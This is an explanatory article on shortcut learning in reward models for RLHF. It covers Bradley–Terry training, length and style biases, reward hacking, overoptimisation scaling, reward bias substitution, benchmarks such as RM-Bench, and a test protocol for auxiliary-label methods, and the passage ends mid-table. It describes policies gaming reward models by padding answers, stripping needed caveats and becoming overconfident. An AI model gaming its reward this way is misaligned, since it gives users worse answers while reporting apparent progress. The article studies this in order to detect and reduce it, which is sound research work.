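# Training reward models with extra labels to reduce reliance on shortcuts

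## How reward models are trained and where shortcuts come from

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to pick out its best answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect many such comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgments. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. In the last step, the language model, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward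 model returns a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not why. A reward model can therefore often reproduce people's choices by relying on features that only correlate with quality, such as length or formatting. One proposed remedy is to train it on additional labels that record more of the reasons for each preference.

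### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks what an €80 jacket costs after a 25% discount and then a further 10% discount. One answer reads: "Taking 25% off €80 leaves €60. The second discount applies to that €60 and takes off another €6, so the jacket costs €54." The other reads: "The discounts add up to 35%. That takes €28 off, so the jacket costs €52." An annotator prefers the first, which is correct. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one preference pair.

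The standard way to learn from such pairs rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the gap between their strengths. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of *a* and the rejected answer a score of *b*, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

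σ(*a* − *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)),

and the Bradley–Terry loss, the quantity that training makes small, is −ln σ(*a* − *b*).

If the €54 answer scores 1.2 and the €52 answer scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Each training step pushes on the gap in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer, so a pair in the wrong order gets more than twice the push of the same pair in the right order (0.69 against 0.31). Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap and the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

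The scores come from a modified language model. An ordinary language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called the last hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into predictions of the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, replaced this final layer with one that projects the list to a single number, and Lambert describes much the same design as today's default. The new layer is called the head. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes the score as φᵀe(x, y), where e(x, y) is the list computed from prompt x and answer y, and φ is a list of weights. The head multiplies each number in e(x, y) by the matching weight and adds up the results.

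Training normally adjusts the head and the network beneath it together. The network's internal features are called the shared representation because any other head that developers attach takes the same list of numbers as input. The head can only weigh what the representation already contains. If the representation contains both correctness and length, the Bradley–Terry loss determines how much weight each receives.

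### What a preference label leaves out

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make an answer good. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) formalise this by dividing the features a model can extract from an answer into spurious and generalisable ones, and assuming that the true reward depends only on the generalisable ones. A reward model has learned a shortcut if its accuracy drops sharply on new data where the generalisable features have the same distribution but the spurious ones no longer correlate with the preferred answer.

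The jacket pair shows how this happens. The preferred answer is both correct and longer, at 23 words against 15. If every training pair were like this, with length measured so that the preferred answer is always one unit longer, a score of *p* times correctness plus *q* times length would give a gap of *p* + *q* on every pair. The following rules all have a gap of 2, so they have the same predicted probability, 0.88, and the same loss, 0.13. They differ only when a correct answer is the shorter one.

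| Rule | Gap on the training pairs | Gap when the correct answer is one unit shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (*p* = 2, *q* = 0) | 2 | 2, picks the correct answer |
| Half and half (*p* = 1, *q* = 1) | 2 | 0, a coin toss |
| Length only (*p* = 0, *q* = 2) | 2 | −2, picks the wrong answer |

Ten million more pairs of the same kind would not settle how the reward model should weigh correctness against length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as a constant added to every score for a given prompt, which does not change the policy that training aims at. But a different trade-off between correctness and length does change that policy.

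In the toy case, gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero raises them at the same rate and ends on the half-and-half rule. If the network's internal signal for length is instead three times as strong as its signal for correctness, the weight on length grows three times as fast and multiplies a signal three times as large. Length then supplies nine tenths of the gap, and the model picks the longer wrong answer. Real networks also change their features as they learn, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it suggests that features that are easy to read off a text have an advantage over features that are harder to compute. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this pattern in mathematics, where Bradley–Terry models have trouble learning whether an answer is correct and rely instead on how detailed the solution looks.

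Real preference data are less tidy than the toy example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue). Always choosing the longer answer matched the label only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, respectively. A large minority of pairs therefore contradict the length rule, and a perfect learner would have noticed that the rule often fails. Yet the scores of reward models trained on these datasets correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

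The same team tracked individual pairs through training and found that the models stayed close to undecided on most of them. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, correlated with response length. Much of what the models learned appears to have come from a small set of easy pairs.

Rebalancing the data by length did not reliably fix this. On WebGPT it removed the correlation, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that the model had relied mostly on length. On RLCD the correlation barely changed (0.62). On Stack the correlation nearly disappeared, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above guessing, so the model had learned something besides length. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but the problem also appears in a newer model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter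 model on a curated dataset. It chose the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was the longer or more heavily formatted one, and 42.4% of the time when the wrong answer was.

Length is the best-studied shortcut, but there are others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the verdicts of four reward models with those of human judges on 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with the human verdicts and at +0.36 with the models'.

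Jargon is the clearest example of amplification. In a sample of the training data, annotators slightly favored jargon, choosing the answer that contained it 54.4% of the time when only one of the two did. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

Annotators had favoured the list in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one answer had one, but on the rewritten pairs, unlike in the previous case, the reward models liked lists about as much as the human judges did. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on whether the reward model is meant to favour what annotators like or what serves the reader. The same question applies to flattery, which people sometimes reward too, so fitting their choices more carefully will not remove it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynaCF* that a long preferred answer does no harm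 if the model still prefers it once the surface features are neutralised.

### From a small reliance to reward hacking

A reward model that relies slightly on length would be tolerable for grading existing answers, but the reliance is a bigger problem when a policy is trained against it. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the original language model, with penalty strength β. Under the optimal policy, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the original model times e^(score/β).

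Suppose the original model would write two equally good answers equally often, and the reward model scores the longer one 0.1 higher purely for its length. On a preference pair this bias is barely noticeable, since it raises the predicted probability that the longer answer is preferred from 50% to 52.5%. But with β at 0.02, a value that Lamparth and colleagues used in one of their experiments, the ideal policy writes the longer answer e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the shorter one. Actual training runs move toward the ideal policy but stop short of it.

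The formula also helps to explain why policies learn shortcuts before they learn to give better answers. It multiplies the original model's probability of giving each answer, and most language models can easily write a longer answer but may almost never produce a correct answer to a hard question. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that optimisation shifts towards surface features because they are easier to generate than better reasoning. Strong optimisation also moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

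Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model without giving better answers. Some researchers use the term only when the answers get worse.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain from training against a reward model comes from longer answers. On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward score remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. In a further run, they replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the original model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The judges may have favoured longer answers, as the team acknowledges, but in this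 comparison that bias would have helped the policy trained on the real reward model, whose answers averaged 230 tokens against 118, and it can't have affected the 2% figure, which was calculated without judges.

### Adding labels that say more

If the trouble is that a preference label says too little, an obvious response is to collect labels that say more and train the reward model to predict those as well. Anything it learns to predict besides the overall preference is an auxiliary target. Three kinds of label dominate the research, and the wrong answer to the jacket question can illustrate each:

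- An attribute rating scores one named quality of an answer: "correctness 1 out of 5, verbosity 2 out of 5."
- A written reason, or rationale, explains the preference: "This answer adds the two discounts together, although the second applies to the reduced price."
- Step labels mark each step of a solution: "step one, adding the discounts, is wrong; step two, taking 35% off €80, is right."

Each kind of extra label adds information that a preference alone lacks. Ratings address what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls scalar collapse, the reduction of every quality to one number. The guide suggests separate heads for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A written reason can state what decided the preference, even if no rating scale covers it. Step labels locate the error, which helps most when a long, tidy solution contains a single bad inference. Lambert notes that step labels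 usually take three values (correct, neutral or incorrect) and apply to the step itself, whether or not the whole solution is on the right track.

Across all three, some labels describe quality and others describe the shortcut. "Correctness 1 out of 5" is a quality label, and training the network to predict it encourages the network to represent correctness. A word count is a shortcut label. Learning to predict word counts would, if anything, make the network represent length more precisely, so developers who use such labels also need a mechanism that keeps length out of the score. A verbosity rating can be either kind of label, depending on whether the developer treats brevity as part of quality or length as a shortcut. Shortcut labels can be very easy to produce, since a program can count words and bold text, but Ye and colleagues observe that annotations of spurious features are often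 hard to obtain, and a simple count can't detect flattery.

A reward model can predict correctness well without using correctness when it scores an answer. In the build described above, the head that predicts correctness reads the same representation as the head that produces the score, but has its own weights. If developers train only the new head and freeze everything else, it may predict correctness very well, but the scores won't change and will depend on length as much as before. If they let the new target change the shared representation, the scores may change too, but any mixture of correctness and length that fits the preference pairs still gives a low Bradley–Terry loss. Written reasons have a similar problem, because a model can give a sensible explanation and base its verdict on something else.

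Training on extra labels may change which features determine a reward model's score, or it may only add outputs alongside the score. Those outputs can still be useful to a person, but the distinction matters for every method of this kind because the policy usually trains on the score alone.

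## How to test whether a reward model relies on a shortcut

Developers have to test the reward model's score directly to find out whether extra labels have changed it. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is a poor guide, because those pairs usually contain the same correlations as the training data. Better tests separate quality from the shortcut. Developers can run the reward model on a benchmark where the answer with better substance has the less appealing style, edit an answer's surface features and check whether the score changes, or optimise against the score and examine the resulting answers. Optimisation takes the most resources, but it is the only one of these tests that covers the kind of answer a trained policy will produce.

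### Pitting style against substance

Early benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this by taking the correct and the incorrect answer from the same model, GPT-4o, for most of their roughly 1,300 prompts. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one right and one wrong. For factual questions, they prompted GPT-4o to insert an error into a correct answer, and annotators confirmed the error.

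Each prompt has a correct answer and a wrong one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Every version of the correct answer is compared with every version of the wrong one, for nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three comparisons (the easy split), the same style in three (normal), and the less elaborate style in three (hard). In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

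Overall accuracy is the average of the three splits, and a preference for one style largely cancels out of it. A reward model that always picked the richer style would get every easy comparison right, every hard one wrong and about half of the normal ones, for an average of 50%. A model that always picked the plainer style would also average 50%. Four of the models that the team tested show a milder form of this (figures in percent):

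| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The two 8-billion-parameter models have about the same average accuracy but differ by more than six points on the hard split. BTRM and SOLAR also have about the same average accuracy, although BTRM strongly favours long, formatted answers and SOLAR somewhat favours short, plain ones. So a method could make a reward model rely less on length without changing its overall accuracy. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is more informative, and a negative gap like SOLAR's means that the model favours short, plain answers.

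Averaging over subjects hides lower scores in some of them. The Skywork model's hard accuracy was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, far worse than guessing. The problem persists with newer base models. For *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and it scored 91.3% on the easy split but 41.3% on the hard one.

RM-Bench also tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model that gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety prompts. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

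RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a reward model can pass it and still rely on another shortcut. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench to test for other shortcuts. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one of similar length, structure and tone. The flaws fall into 13 categories, including invented authority and "hedge stripping", the removal of caveats that the answer needs. Eight reward models chose the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but an average can hide a weakness in one category. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B averaged 74.2% but chose the good answer in only 21.4% of the hedge-stripping pairs.

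Benchmark scores also predict the results of training only loosely. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the performance of policies trained against four reward models and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, an older benchmark, the correlation was 0.21. Because the comparison used only four reward models, it is at most suggestive evidence that RM-Bench scores predict policy performance.

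### Editing the surface and keeping the content

A more direct test changes the surface of one answer without changing its content, then compares the scores before and after. In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues define two such measures and use them to reweight training examples. Both use the margin, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. The margin shift is the absolute difference between the margins before and after the edit. A preference flip occurs when the edited answer scores below the rejected one.

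Suppose that, on the earlier jacket question, a reward model favours the correct 23-word answer by a margin of 1.2. A tester shortens that answer to "€80 less 25% is €60; €60 less 10% is €54" and leaves the wrong answer alone. The margin drops to −0.3, so the margin shift is |1.2 − (−0.3)| = 1.5 and the preference has flipped. The predicted probability that people prefer the correct answer falls from 77% to 43%, although the shortened answer is still correct and shows the same steps.

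Testers need both the average shift and the flip rate, which is the share of pairs that flip. A pair whose margin falls from 4.0 to 2.5 shifts by 1.5 but doesn't flip, so the flip rate doesn't capture reliance in pairs where the margin started out large. Raw shifts depend on the scale of the scores, since multiplying all of a model's scores by ten also multiplies its shifts by ten. Dividing the shifts by the model's typical margin size corrects for this.

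The *DynaCF* definition also counts a flip whenever the edited margin is negative, even if the model ranked the pair in the wrong order before the edit. A test is cleaner if it counts only pairs that started in the right order. A reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would hardly shift, so a test should also include some edits that change the content, such as replacing €54 with €52, to check that the score changes.

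It is hard to change a response's surface features without also changing its substance. Liu and colleagues concede that their rule-based edits may sometimes alter useful information or leave part of the cue in place. Turning a numbered list into a paragraph can make instructions harder to follow, in which case a lower score is fair. Flattery and misplaced confidence are even harder to remove without changing anything else. Testers can also edit only the shortcuts they think of, and a policy in training can find others.

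### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This involves no training, but as n grows, the selected answers increasingly show whatever features the reward model scores highly.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested their own method on reWordBench, a benchmark of rewrites that preserve meaning. They also tested it with best-of-n at increasing n, because rare shortcuts typically appear only when n is large. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates. The chance that at least one answer contains the phrase is 2% among 4 answers and 87% among 405.

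Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new answers and the original model's. For each new answer, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, and then average over the new answers. For best-of-n, as long as no two answers tie,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. To see why, describe each answer by the fraction *u* of the original model's answers that score below it. For a single random answer, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n·*u*^(n−1), so selection makes an answer at *u* exactly that many times as likely. The average logarithm is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log *u*, and for the best of n answers the average of log *u* is −1/n.

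For n = 405, log n is 6.004 and (n − 1)/n is 0.998, so the KL divergence is about 5.0. Each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many answers, so a divergence of 10 requires about 60,000. Reinforcement learning can reach larger divergences because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

Finding where a rising score stops meaning better answers requires measuring quality throughout optimisation, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised against each proxy while tracking both scores. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold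 score rose and then fell.

Under best-of-n, the gold score closely followed *d*(*A* − *Bd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *A* and *B* are fitted constants. Under reinforcement learning, it followed *d*(*A* − *B* log *d*). *A* sets the early gain, and *B* sets how fast the proxy's flaws offset that gain. If *A* were 1 and *B* were 0.25, best-of-n would reach its peak gold score of 1.00 at a KL divergence of 4, or n of about 148. The gold score would still be 0.99 at n = 405 but would fall to 0.66 by n = 60,000. A tester who stopped at n = 16, where the KL divergence is only 1.8, would see only improvement.

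The KL divergence is a good measure of how far optimisation has gone within one method, but it is unreliable for comparing methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose and then fell at far larger KL divergences under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

This design is weak because the gold standard is also a reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models correlate substantially, and that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Suppose true quality is correctness alone, the gold score is correctness plus 0.5 per unit of length, and the proxy score is correctness plus 0.7 per unit of length. Padding then raises both scores without improving the answer, so the graph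 appears to show progress. A gold reward model trained on similar preferences may well share the shortcut, so known answers, unit tests or fresh human judgments are better standards where they exist.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It fits a law that links performance to both the KL divergence and the amount of preference data, and this law explains 97% to 99% of the variation. The law closely describes how proxies depart from the gold model, but it does not show whether the gold model has shortcuts of its own.

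### Reward bias substitution

If a developer corrects a reward model that overrates length, optimisation may then exploit some other flaw. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gave an early hint of this in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Lamparth and colleagues call the general pattern "reward bias substitution", in which fixing one bias redirects optimisation onto features that correlate with that bias.

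They demonstrated it with a length penalty, which subtracted λ points from each reward per 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. They ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each value of λ.

As intended, the penalty shortened the average answer, from 204 to 170 tokens as λ rose, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. But the confidence the policy expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one (the AUROC) fell from 0.72 to 0.65.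 A measure of sycophancy showed no significant change. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, not ordinary training.

A length penalty may discourage hedging because hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers as confident, much as they did in the hedge-stripping pairs. But the experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the fall in accuracy. With shorter answers, the policy may have had less room to recall a fact before committing to it. The experiment also covers only one small policy and one reward model. Still, a developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

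Lamparth and colleagues classify such results by comparing two ideal policies, one optimised against the original reward model and one against the corrected version. They check whether true quality changed and whether any shortcut other than the targeted one became more or less common.

| True quality | Other shortcuts stay the same | Another shortcut changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
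| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length-penalty experiment falls under harmful substitution. The classification needs only the two changes to occur together, and neither has to cause the other.

#### Why audit data cannot settle it

Most reward model tests, such as RM-Bench, use audit data, a fixed set of answers that does not depend on the policy. Policy-induced data are the answers a policy gives after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues prove that audit data alone cannot always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every audit answer.

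Their proof is a small construction. Let each answer have a length, a confidence and a quality, all measured relative to an average of zero. The reward model adds up all three, true quality is the third alone, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the audit data the three features are independent. Now deploy the same reward model with four different original language models, which differ only in how the features correlate in their own answers. With the penalty strength β set to 1, the correction has these effects:

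| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Before the correction, the policy was rewarded for length, so its answers also gained whatever traits went with length in the original model's answers. The correction removes these side effects, which improves quality if the model's long answers tend to be worse and lowers it if they tend to be better. The reward model, the correction and the audit data are the same in all four rows, so any given audit would produce the same score for each row.

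This is an existence proof, and it assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum of the usual training objective with β held fixed. It also assumes that the features are distinct, that the tester has decided which of them are shortcuts, and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. Confidence and length more or less meet this last condition, but length and the number of bullet points do not, because a two-word answer can't contain ten bullet points. The construction uses linear rewards and normally distributed features to simplify the algebra, but the claim doesn't depend on either.

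Above all, the audit data must differ from what the original model would write. A tester who samples the audit answers from the original model and knows β can estimate the optimised policy's behaviour by weighting each answer by e^(score/β). But this estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours answers that the original model rarely gives, which is where reward hacking tends to occur. Benchmarks are still useful despite the theorem, because a poor hard-split score indicates a problem, although a good score does not guarantee that a correction will work with every policy.

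Rankings also omit the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all accuracies and flips unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. In the earlier example, where a small length bonus made the longer answer 148 times as likely as the shorter one, doubling the scores raises that factor to about 22,000. Corrections often change the scale of the scores as a side effect, so two reward models with the same accuracy can produce quite different policies.

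Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester who measures true quality and every listed shortcut in the answers of both optimised policies can always identify the right outcome. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, and nobody has a perfect measure of true quality, but the proof still shows what to measure. A test that finds no substitution rules it out only among the listed shortcuts.

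#### What published methods have measured

The team surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. For five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting; two of these results come from the team's own re-evaluation. Of the other 25, 12 reported better quality after optimisation but did not track a stated list of other shortcuts, and 13 did not measure quality after optimisation. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers. Many of the methods may work well, but the measurements needed to confirm this are missing.

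Measuring the correlation between score and length across all prompts can mislead, because it mixes a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher with the fact that some questions need longer answers. In the re-evaluation, the team applied a published length calibration, which adjusts scores after training, to five reward models. Across all answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the calibration cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models gave shorter answers higher scores after calibration. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

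Shortcuts correlate with each other in ways that are hard to guess. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not measurably do so in the team's training runs.

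### A test protocol

The following protocol draws on these results and applies to any method that adds labels to reward model training.

1. Train a comparison model on the same preference pairs, from the same starting network, without the extra labels. Use several random seeds for both. Without this comparison, a better base model can pass for a better method.
2. Before looking at any results, list the shortcuts to track. Include some that the method does not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend length, confidence and sycophancy as a minimum.
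3. Run a benchmark that sets style against substance, and report the easy, normal and hard splits separately for each subject.
4. Edit the surface of a sample of answers, have people confirm that the content survived, and report the flip rate and the rescaled margin shift. Add edits that change the content, to which the score should respond. For a generative reward model that only names a winner, report flips alone. Whether its written reasons are right is a separate measurement.
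5. Run best-of-n with at least two original language models from different families. One pool of several hundred answers per prompt is enough to estimate the results for every smaller n. Plot quality against the KL divergence, and measure quality with known answers, unit tests or people wherever possible.
6. In the selected answers, measure every shortcut on the list, comparing answers to the same prompt. Report how the spread of the reward scores differs between the two reward models.
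7. If the budget allows, repeat steps 5 and 6 with a short run of reinforcement learning, which reaches answers that best-of-n will not find.

A method passes if quality rises by more than its sampling error and no listed shortcut changes by more than its own. If quality rises but another shortcut also changes, the method may still be worth using, but the next round of training starts with a new bias. If quality falls and the other shortcuts don't change, the developer can try applying the correction at half strength, which sometimes recovers the loss. If no partial strength does, the feature was probably informative about quality, at least in that policy's answers, and the developer should reconsider whether to call it a shortcut.

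## When an extra training target changes what the model learns

A reward model with an auxiliary target usually minimises the preference loss plus λ times the auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss can affect the preference score only by changing the shared representation. That change can help if it strengthens features that the preference loss alone leaves weak, limits overfitting, or takes up capacity that the shortcut would otherwise use. None of these effects is guaranteed to remove a bias that comes from the annotators.

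### How an extra target can help

In the jacket example, checking the discounts is harder than counting words. If length ranks most of the training pairs correctly, the preference loss soon becomes small and provides little training signal for learning the arithmetic. A correctness rating continues to provide that signal when length predicts correctness less well than it predicts preference.

In the earlier calculation, a strong length signal accounted for nine tenths of the gap between the two scores. If training on correctness ratings tripled the correctness signal, length would account for only half, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain. The representation can have this effect because the preference pairs in that example don't determine how much the score should depend on length and how much on correctness.

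An extra target can also make the model less sensitive to which examples happen to be in a small dataset. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this argument mathematically in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, for reward models that also predict attribute ratings. They split a score's expected error into squared bias, variance between training sets, and label noise. Ratings that correlate with overall quality provide extra information about the network's parameters, so the parameter estimates vary less and the error falls.

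But the proof assumes the bias is approximately zero, and it measures error against the score that the ideal parameters would give. If annotators systematically favour length, the parameters that best predict their choices will also score longer responses higher. Suppose models trained on different small samples give length a weight between 0.6 and 1.4, averaging 1.0. An auxiliary target might narrow the range to 0.8–1.2, but the average would still be 1.0.

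### Why a bias in the preference labels survives

A small example shows when competition for capacity does lower the weight on length. Each answer has a substance *s* and a length *l*, which are independent and have equal variance. Annotators' preferences follow *s* + *l*, so they value length as much as substance. A clean attribute label measures *s* alone. The model minimises squared error on both targets with equal weight, which keeps the algebra simple.

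Suppose first that the shared representation is a single number, *z* = *s* + *r* × *l*. Each head can only multiply *z* by a constant, so both heads must use the same ratio *r* of length to substance. With both variances set to 1, the heads together explain this much of the variance in their targets:

(1 + *r*)² / (1 + *r*²) + 1 / (1 + *r*²).

The first term is for the preference and the second for the attribute. Setting the derivative to zero gives *r*² + *r* = 1, so *r* is about 0.62. Without the attribute label, the best ratio would be 1.0. With it, the model explains about 95% of the variance in the preference labels instead of all of it.

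If the raters who supply the attribute label are also swayed by length, so that the label measures *s* + 0.8 × *l*, the best ratio falls only to about 0.90. Raising the weight on the auxiliary loss to 10 lowers the ratio to 0.82, and no weight can bring it below 0.8. With the clean label, a weight of 10 would lower the ratio to about 0.10, but the model would explain only about 60% of the variance in the preferences.

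If the representation has two numbers instead of one, it can store *s* and *l* separately. The attribute head then predicts its target exactly, and the preference head gives both features a weight of 1.0. Fitting one target doesn't worsen the fit to the other, so the auxiliary label leaves the preference score unchanged.

Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the network's weights, which discourages the use of a second dimension but doesn't rule it out. In the middle row of the table, the loss is half the squared error plus 0.15 times the sum of squared weights in the heads and the representation.

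| Shared representation | Length's weight relative to substance, clean label | Same, label contaminated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Two dimensions with weight decay | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Two dimensions | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The contaminated label gives the same result in the first two rows because it is so similar to the preference that a separate dimension would improve the fit by less than it would add to the penalty.

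The result for two dimensions also holds for the Bradley–Terry loss. If the probability of each choice follows σ of the difference in *s* + *l*, then with enough data, a model that reproduces that difference has the lowest loss. A real reward model's last hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so it has ample room for both substance and length. Limited data, weight decay and early stopping can still keep a trained model from reaching its best fit, but any benefit that depends on these limits should shrink as training improves.

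The two situations therefore call for different remedies. In the jacket example, length happened to accompany correctness, and more evidence about correctness could help the model separate the two. In the example with *s* and *l*, annotators favoured length itself, so a model that predicts their choices well has to favour it too. Real preference data probably contain some of both situations.

### What shortcut studies in other fields found

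Researchers have tested these mechanisms on image and text classifiers, where the right answer is known and the shortcut is easier to isolate. Most of this work predates current language models, but it shows which of the possible benefits appear in practice.

#### The network may already have the right features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the bird. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handled worst, then repeated the test with a plain grey background.

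| Training images with matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

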